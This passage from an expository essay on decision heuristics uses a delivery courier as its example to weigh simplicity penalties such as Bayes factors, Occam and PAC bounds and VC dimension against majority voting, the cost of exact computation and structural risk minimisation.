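These are good reasons, but they depend on having little data, little time or other people to deal with. None of them makes a policy better just because it is simple. If the courier's phone can easily run a complicated policy that has done well in plenty of tests, its complexity is hardly a reason to reject it.

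### A penalty that applies to psychologists

Psychologists who explain behaviour with a toolbox of heuristics have a similar problem. They can explain any choice after the fact by adding another heuristic to the toolbox. Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013), in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, call this "strategy sprawl", and propose to control it by comparing how probable each model makes the observed choices. For a model M with unknown parameters θ, the probability of the data D is

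$$p(D\mid M)=\int p(D\mid\theta,M)\,p(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta$$

The Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the observed data. A flexible model has to spread its probability over many possible results, so it assigns less to each.

For example, suppose strategies A and B lead to different options in 40 choices, and a person follows A every time. If we ignore mistakes, a model with only A gives these choices a probability of 1. In a toolbox model, the person uses A for an unknown share β of choices and B for the rest, with every β from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of the 40 choices is then ∫₀¹β⁴⁰dβ = 1/41, so the data favour the simpler model by 41 to 1.

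Scheibehenne and colleagues simulated 80 choices, using models that also allowed for mistakes, and found a Bayes factor of about 40 in such a case. When the simulated person used B for 16 of the 80 choices, the data favoured the toolbox by 19 to 1. The penalty is therefore easy to overcome if people do use more than one strategy.

They also reanalysed the experiment by Rieskamp and Otto, in which feedback taught 20 people to use take-the-best and another 20 to add up all the cues by weight. A toolbox with both strategies described 16 of the first group better than take-the-best alone. In the second group, adding up the cues by weight described 14 people better on its own than the toolbox did. Including tallying in the toolbox as a third strategy made it describe most participants less well. This evidence against tallying is fairly weak, though, because the experiment wasn't designed to detect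 it. Even if someone had always added up the cues by weight, their data would have favoured the smaller toolbox by only about 12 or 13 to 1.

The penalty helps a psychologist decide how many strategies to include in a model of someone's behaviour, not how many that person should use. A courier might do very well with six heuristics, each used on the rounds it suits, even if a psychologist with 48 observations has no good evidence for more than two of them. Another courier might fit a one-strategy model perfectly because they always use the same bad rule.

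### Herrmann's objection

A theorem that Anselm Blumer and three colleagues published in 1987, in a paper called "Occam's Razor", seems to offer more direct support for simplicity. Suppose a reasoner considers r rules for classifying cases. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time has a chance of less than (1 − ε)ⁿ of being right on n independent cases. The chance that any such rule gets through the test without a mistake is therefore at most

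$$r(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

There are about 2 million rules of 20 binary digits or fewer. If one of them is right on 167 cases in a row, the reasoner can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most 10%. There are so many more rules of up to 200 digits that the reasoner needs 1,351 cases for the same confidence. So it seems that we should trust a simple rule on less evidence than a complicated one.

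Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, argues that the theorem doesn't support this. He proves a very similar theorem about complex rules, which would be a reason to favour complexity if we interpreted it the same way. The calculation uses only the number of rules, so the same bound holds for any equally small set fixed in advance.

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, had made the same point ten years earlier with an example. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), he numbers all possible rules and considers only those with numbers of the form

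$$m^{m^m}$$

where m is a prime no greater than the number of cases. For 100 cases there are 25 such rules. Most of them are enormously long, since even m = 5 gives a number with 2,185 digits. But if one of them classifies all 100 cases correctly, the reasoner has excellent evidence for it. The chance that any of the 25 with an error rate above 10% would do so is at most 25 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0007.

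The statistical protection depends on how many heuristics a courier tests, not on how simple they are. A courier who tests ten intricate heuristics gets the same protection as one who tests ten short ones, provided both choose their ten before looking at the results.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that "the most complex rules" isn't well defined, because one can always write a rule in a longer way. Shalizi thinks this is a little unfair to Herrmann, because which rules are simplest also depends on how one writes them down.

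Their other, better reply is that the bound is useful only if the set contains a good rule, and an arbitrary set of 25 complicated rules almost certainly doesn't. Someone who starts with the shortest rules and gradually allows longer ones will eventually reach a correct rule if there is one, without knowing anything else about it. The search can't go from longest to shortest, because there is no longest rule. Finding the shortest rule that fits is often NP-hard, but the search only has to find one that is short enough for the amount of data.

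Keinath-Esmail and Louis nevertheless agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple rules are more likely to be true. They defend simplicity as a practical way to organise a search, and say that other measures with a natural starting point could serve the same purpose. The philosopher Kevin Kelly has a more ambitious theory of this kind, in which preferring the simplest theory that fits the evidence leads to the truth faster. Shalizi is sympathetic to it in *Occam's Razor* (2016), but doesn't find the proofs' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" entirely convincing.

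For the courier, this argument supports trying a few simple heuristics first and adding others if those do badly, but not keeping a simple heuristic after a more complicated one has clearly done better.

### How many heuristics is one heuristic?

It is also unclear how to count heuristics. A courier could count the rule "drive to the nearest place, but finish each district before leaving it" as one heuristic or two. We can describe any toolbox of heuristics, together with its method for choosing among them, as one heuristic with many branches. The courier could therefore follow the advice to use few heuristics by redescribing how they choose routes, without changing the routes.

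Counting adjustable numbers doesn't work either. Sterkenburg, in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, uses the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of three, because they can separate three suitably placed points in every possible way, but no set of four. Rules based on the curve sin(αx) have an infinite VC dimension, although α is the only adjustable number. A thousand fixed yes-or-no rules have a VC dimension of at most nine, because labelling ten cases in every possible way would take 1,024 rules. So a courier with one adjustable heuristic may be more likely to overfit than a courier with a thousand fixed ones.

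This measure improves the advice to keep a small toolbox. Sterkenburg argues that keeping the class of candidates simple is a means to an end. If the class is limited enough for the amount of data, the reasoner can probably find a candidate close to the best in the class, as in Gupta and Roughgarden's theorem, and will probably notice if every candidate in it is poor. With an unlimited class, the reasoner might find a candidate with a perfect record and learn nothing from it. This justification doesn't assume that the world is simple.

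Exact procedures complicate the count in another way, because they often contain heuristics. CPLEX uses them to find good early solutions, among other things. These heuristics don't make the final answer worse, because CPLEX doesn't stop until it has verified that no other answer is better. The count in premise 3 should therefore include only the unproved steps that the procedure doesn't check later.

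### When more heuristics are safer

Premise 3 concerns plans in which everything has to work. A reasoner can often use several heuristics in a way that doesn't require this. Suppose three methods predict whether the courier will finish by noon, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3+3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2=0.896$$

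One heuristic is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of five is right 94% of the time.

Taking a majority vote helps only if the methods are good and reasonably independent. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. If one method is right 90% of the time and the other two only 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, so the courier should ignore the two weaker ones. But a courier who drops two good, independent methods to keep the toolbox small will make about twice as many mistakes as one who keeps all three.

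The case for using many heuristics is even stronger when checking an answer is easy. Suppose each of ten heuristics has a 30% chance of finding a route under 90 km, again independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. The phone can add up the length of each route and keep the shortest, so a heuristic that fails only uses up computing time.

### The price of avoiding heuristics

The last-resort advice has a different weakness, because an exact procedure can be feasible but not worth using. At £0.50 a minute, running Concorde for 30 seconds costs the courier £0.25. If the exact route is likely to be only half a kilometre shorter than the heuristic's, it would save £0.20 at £0.40 a kilometre, so the courier should use the heuristic.

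If "unaffordable" means "not worth doing", the advice is correct but only repeats the rule for deciding whether a computation is worth doing. That rule already allows for the risk that the heuristic returns a bad route, so a reasoner who also avoided heuristics on principle would count that risk twice.

Premise 5 is also less helpful than it looks, because the courier must still assume that Concorde will finish in time and that the distances it is given are accurate. If the inputs are rough estimates, a simple rule may predict better than an exact calculation, as the town average did for Mill Lane.

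Limiting the candidates to simple ones can increase the computing needed to find a good one. Keinath-Esmail and Louis describe a case from learning theory. Suppose the courier wants a rule for late rounds that lists three alternatives, such as "rain on a school day, or roadworks on a market day, or snow". Finding such a rule that fits the records is NP-hard. But a fast method exists if the courier considers every rule that is a list of requirements, each met by any one of three conditions. This larger class includes all the original rules. The courier would need more records to avoid overfitting, but far less computing.

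### The advice that survives

A courier can decide how large a toolbox to use by adding the margin to each toolbox's measured failure rate and choosing the lowest total. This is a version of structural risk minimisation, a method Sterkenburg defends for trading fit against simplicity. Suppose the courier has records of 1,000 rounds and compares three toolboxes. The failure rates are invented, and the margins are calculated by dividing a total risk of 5% equally between the toolboxes.

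| Toolbox | Measured failure rate | Margin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One heuristic for every round | 20% | 4.9 points | 24.9% |
| Two heuristics, assigned to 20 kinds of round | 12% | 9.7 points | 21.7% |
| Ten heuristics, assigned to 20 kinds of round | 8% | 15.9 points | 23.9% |

The toolbox with two heuristics has the lowest sum, so it is the safest choice on this evidence. If the firm pools 10,000 rounds from all its couriers and the measured rates stay the same, the sums become 21.5%, 15.1% and 13.0%, and the toolbox with ten heuristics is best.

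So the small-toolbox conclusion holds when a reasoner must choose among methods on limited evidence. The reasoner should keep the number of alternatives small relative to the number of cases it can test them on, and add alternatives as it gathers more cases. This applies to exact procedures too if the reasoner chooses among them by their past speed. It doesn't apply to heuristics whose answers the reasoner can check, and it isn't a reason to drop good methods that make different mistakes.

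Only a weaker version of the last-resort conclusion holds. If an exact procedure answers the same question from the same information and uses no more resources, including time, the reasoner should use it. This matters most in a long chain of steps that must all work, where each use of even a reliable heuristic adds a noticeable risk of failure. When the exact procedure uses more resources, the reasoner has to weigh the extra resources against that risk, and the heuristic may well be the better choice.
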